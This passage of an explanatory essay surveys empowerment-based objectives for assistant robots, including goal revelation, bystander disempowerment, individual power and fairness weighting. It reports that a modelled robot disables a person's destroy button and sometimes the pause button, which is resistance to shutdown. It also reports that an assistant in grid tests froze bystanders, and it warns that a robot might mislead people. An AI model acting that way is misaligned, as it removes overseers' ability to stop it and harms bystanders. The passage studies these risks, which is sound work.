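The first term, $B$, comes from how often people attain their goals. An observer who sees a goal attained can guess that the person was pursuing it. If people succeed with average probability $q$, and no history satisfies two goals at once, this guess is right at least that often. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives the least that the history must reveal, for $q$ of at least $1/N$:

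$$B = \log_2 N - H(q) - (1-q)\log_2(N-1)$$

With four goals and 90% success, $B$ is 1.37 bits, as for the animal choosing among four doors.

The other two inequalities are simpler. A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the history can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey. The person's actual behavior is one of the policies that empowerment maximizes over, so it can't convey more information than the maximum.

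People who reliably attain their goals must therefore have a certain amount of empowerment, but someone can have empowerment without attaining any goals. On the switchboard, goal revelation is zero because someone pursuing one of the four goals has no reason to touch the switches.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has a button for each of two goals, and each button works 90% of the time. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone swaps the wires, each button produces the other result. An observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, and the person's empowerment is unchanged, but their success rate falls from 90% to zero.

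This assumes the person keeps pressing the same button. Most people would notice the swap after a few tries, so it matters most when they get only one try, as with an emergency control.

#### How often the measures agree

To test less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the guaranteed minimum $B$ 0.274 bits.

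In 57.8% of the worlds, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. The same state was best by both goal revelation and $B$ in 41.8%. Picking one of 50 states at random would give only 2% agreement, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the result with a coin flip. On average, the state with the most goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its world.

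Still, the simulation's design favored agreement between empowerment and goal revelation, because every outcome was a possible goal, so no control was useless, and none of the worlds had swapped wires. Even so, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.86 in worlds with three outcomes to 0.70 in worlds with eight.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also suggest a way to monitor systems already in use, by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If the rates are 80% and 50%, the history must contain at least 0.28 bits of information about people's goals. The figure is also positive when people do worse than chance, so one has to check which rate is higher. They advise against training a system on this measure, since that would corrupt it.

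### Harm to bystanders

An assistant can also serve one person at the expense of another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define bystander disempowerment by comparing an assistant's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

Here $J_B(\pi)$ is the sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over time when the assistant follows $\pi$. The assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive. In the experiments, the reference assistant acted at random.

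Yang and colleagues generated 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked to a goal, which then reappeared elsewhere. The assistant learned either to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Each row of the table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander across 100 layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
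|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates range from 27% to 96%, but the assistant that inferred goals had the highest. Yang and colleagues think it froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to stop those movements because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moves at random.

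More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. When the assistant maximized the user's empowerment, letting it move any box lowered the rate from 56% to 31%, possibly because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes pushed them toward the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal for the rest of the run.

The definition counts any decrease, however small, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was random could reach a rate of about half. The rates for empowerment show that harm is common, but not that the objective is biased toward causing it.

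Whether an assistant counts as disempowering a bystander also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user had nothing to gain from that corner. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes free the bystander. It would not have counted if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

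An obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, where people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximizing the sum instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and Yang and colleagues found no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each person.

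### Options now and interests later

People sometimes want fewer options. Suppose a hospital patient who is trying to quit smoking asks a robot to lock up their cigarettes for a month. In the next hour the patient could smoke, read, sleep or go for a walk, and these four options give them 2 bits of empowerment. Locking up the cigarettes would leave three options, or 1.58 bits, so a robot that maximizes the patient's empowerment over the next hour would refuse.

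Removing an option never raises channel capacity by itself, so a commitment can increase empowerment only if it opens up other options within the horizon, such as stairs the patient could climb with healthier lungs. If the robot looks far enough ahead to include the stairs, its estimates of empowerment may differ little between most everyday situations. The robot would also give no weight to the patient's request.

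Shared rules create a similar problem. A one-way rule in a long hospital corridor lowers a porter's two-step empowerment from 2.32 to 1.58 bits. Without the rule, trolleys meet head-on and nobody gets through. But a robot that looks only two steps ahead can detect the blockage only when a collision is imminent. According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a simple robot that maximized channel capacity would ignore social norms.

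An assistant with a short horizon can also miss a person's slowly growing reliance on it. Oberman (2026) proves in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that as people follow more of an adviser's recommendations, the results they can guarantee for themselves stay the same or get worse. The proof assumes the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. Oberman's adviser seeks approval rather than human empowerment, but an assistant that seeks human empowerment over a short horizon could overlook the same loss.

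### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose measuring people's ability to attain goals. The robot has a list of goals a person might have, but doesn't try to work out which one they do have. For each goal $g$, it estimates $C_h(g)$, the probability that person $h$ would attain the goal if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

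$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1$$

A person who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits.

The exponent $\zeta$ expresses a preference for reliability. Suppose a person in one room has two buttons, each of which always produces a different outcome. In a second room, each button picks at random between two outcomes of its own, so the person can get any one of four outcomes half the time. Empowerment is 1 bit in both rooms, because the outcome always shows which button the person pressed. With $\zeta = 2$, individual power is 1 bit in the first room but $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits in the second.

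*A Fair Objective* derives this formula from seven conditions. The first four make individual power depend on a sum over goals:

- Only the probabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Raising any of the probabilities increases power.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them offers more power.
- Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing.

The fifth condition, preference for reliability, is that shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The sixth is that delaying every goal equally does not change the ranking of situations, which makes each term a power of the probability. The last is that power over two unrelated matters adds up, which requires the logarithm.

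With the four original goals on the list, individual power gives the right answer on the switchboard. The useful controls give the person 2 bits, while with the board the probability of reaching each goal is zero. But this result depends on which goals are listed. *A Fair Objective* suggests that one could avoid choosing goals by counting every possible state as a goal. The board would then offer 64 attainable goals and the useful controls only five, including the starting state, so the robot would turn on the board again.

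#### Allowing for mistakes

Individual power also depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks the one they want 95% of the time, and does worse as the number of options grows. In Heitzig and Potham's model, they would pick the one they want 53% of the time with 19 options and 17% with 100. Empowerment is higher with 100 options (6.64 bits) than with 19 (4.25 bits). With $\zeta = 2$, however, individual power is highest with 19 options, at 2.40 bits, and falls to 1.51 bits with 100.

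The person may not consider this menu the best, because they would get what they want barely half the time. With $\zeta = 3$, the robot would offer about ten options, and the person would succeed 69% of the time.

The model also gives the robot a reason to explain itself. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them. If the robot does A regardless, the person has 0 bits of individual power. If it promises to do A when they press one button and B when they press the other, and they always press the right one, they have 1 bit. If it has the same plan but keeps it secret, the person has to guess, and with $\zeta = 2$ their power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.25) = -1$ bit, which is worse than having no choice. Empowerment is 1 bit with or without the promise, because the buttons work equally well in both cases.

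But if the robot expects the person to press the right button less than 71% of the time, the person's individual power is higher when the robot does A without asking. If the person makes fewer mistakes, the robot may ask for confirmation instead. *A Fair Objective* calculates that a robot should ask once if the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and each step of delay takes 1% off the value of success. Asking once raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly.

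### Sharing power between people and over time

To compare situations that affect several people, *A Fair Objective* combines their individual power in a way that gives more weight to those who have little:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

$\xi$ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. Suppose a user and a bystander each have 1 bit, and the robot can raise the user to 5 bits by reducing the bystander to zero. A robot that maximizes the plain sum would do this, because the sum rises from 2 to 5 bits. A robot that maximizes $P$ with $\xi = 1$ would not, because $P$ falls from 0 to −0.04. If the bystander kept half a bit, $P$ would rise to 0.44 and the second robot would also act.

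Heitzig and Potham describe this as protecting a person's last choice between two options. With $\xi = 1$, no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can outweigh the loss of that choice, but raising two such people above 2 bits each can. The protection holds against gains to $k$ others only if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, so protecting each patient in a ward of 100 requires a $\xi$ of at least about 6.6. The designer therefore has to know how many people the robot will affect, or choose a $\xi$ so high that the robot gives almost all weight to whoever has the least power.

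A similar formula combines power over time and over uncertain futures:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

Here $P_u$ is the combined power at time $u$, and $\gamma$ sets how much the robot discounts each later step. A higher $\eta$ makes periods of low power count more heavily, and a higher $\rho$ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty.

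Suppose a patient has 1 bit of individual power, and an operation would leave them with none for a day and 3 bits every day after that. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, the robot favors the operation if $\gamma$ is above 0.57, meaning that each day counts for more than 57% as much as the day before. Under this approach, the robot can therefore accept a temporary loss for a lasting gain, but the designer has to decide how much weight it gives to the future.

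### Soft maximization, and what the tests showed

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximize this quantity fully, because the formula probably leaves out important aspects of power. In soft maximization, the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power it expects from that action. With $\beta = 5$, an action whose $Q$ is 1 bit higher is 32 times as likely to be chosen. A lower $\beta$ makes the robot less likely to exploit an error in the formula, but more likely to do something it correctly considers harmful.

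They tested the approach in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behavior, but Franzmeyer and colleagues' helpers also learned to open doors, and they didn't need a list of goals. The test included only one person, so it couldn't show whether the robot would share power fairly among people.

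The other results are calculations in small models, and some are less reassuring. In one model from *A Fair Objective*, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it. The robot usually disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. It leaves the pause button on if the person rarely uses it. For example, if the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, the robot disables the pause button when it expects them to press it more often than about one step in 11.

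A robot whose only objective is people's power can thus still resist being switched off. The calculation assumes that the robot is helping. If it is doing harm that its model doesn't include, it will disable the pause button when people most need it. *A Fair Objective* also warns that the robot might mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs would help them attain more goals.

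### What the repairs put back

The proposed alternatives require a list of goals, a model of the person and a fairness rule, none of which empowerment requires, at least not explicitly.

Which goals belong on the list is partly a factual matter, since one can find out what people tend to want, but how finely to divide them is not. As with the soup recipes, listing "raise the bed" once for each of ten heights would make the robot give the bed more weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could also exploit the choice of goals, and they don't consider empowerment, goal revelation or individual power a safe objective by itself.

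The model of the person is the most factual of the three, because researchers can check it against what people do. But the robot's response to people's mistakes also depends on $\zeta$, which expresses a judgement about how much reliability is worth. The fairness rule is explicitly a value assumption. No experiment could reveal the correct $\xi$, and *A Fair Objective* calls all such parameters normative.

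One reason to accept these assumptions is that the robot wouldn't be neutral without them. An assistant that maximizes only its user's empowerment gives the bystander zero weight, just as the hospital robot's reward gave zero weight to sleep. Using channel capacity as the objective also assumes that every arrangement of the switchboard is worth having.

The new assumptions are also more general than the terms of a typical reward function. A designer has to decide how much inequality between people is acceptable, but doesn't have to assign points to a patient's sleep. The same rule could apply in a hospital ward and a kitchen, and people who disagree with it can see which number they are disputing. Society already makes judgements of this kind. Heitzig and Potham, for example, relate protecting a person's last choice to the idea of minimal individual rights.

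Listing many possible goals is also easier for the robot than correctly guessing what one person wants. Even if the list omits the patient's actual goal, the robot may still help by unlocking the door for the sake of other goals. When the robot has evidence about what someone wants, *A Fair Objective* suggests giving likelier goals more weight in the sum. With $\zeta = 1$ and no delay, the weighted sum is Kreps's formula for the value of a menu when each taste is satisfied by a single item. The faster the robot updates the weights, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant that infers a goal, and the worse it does when it infers the wrong one.
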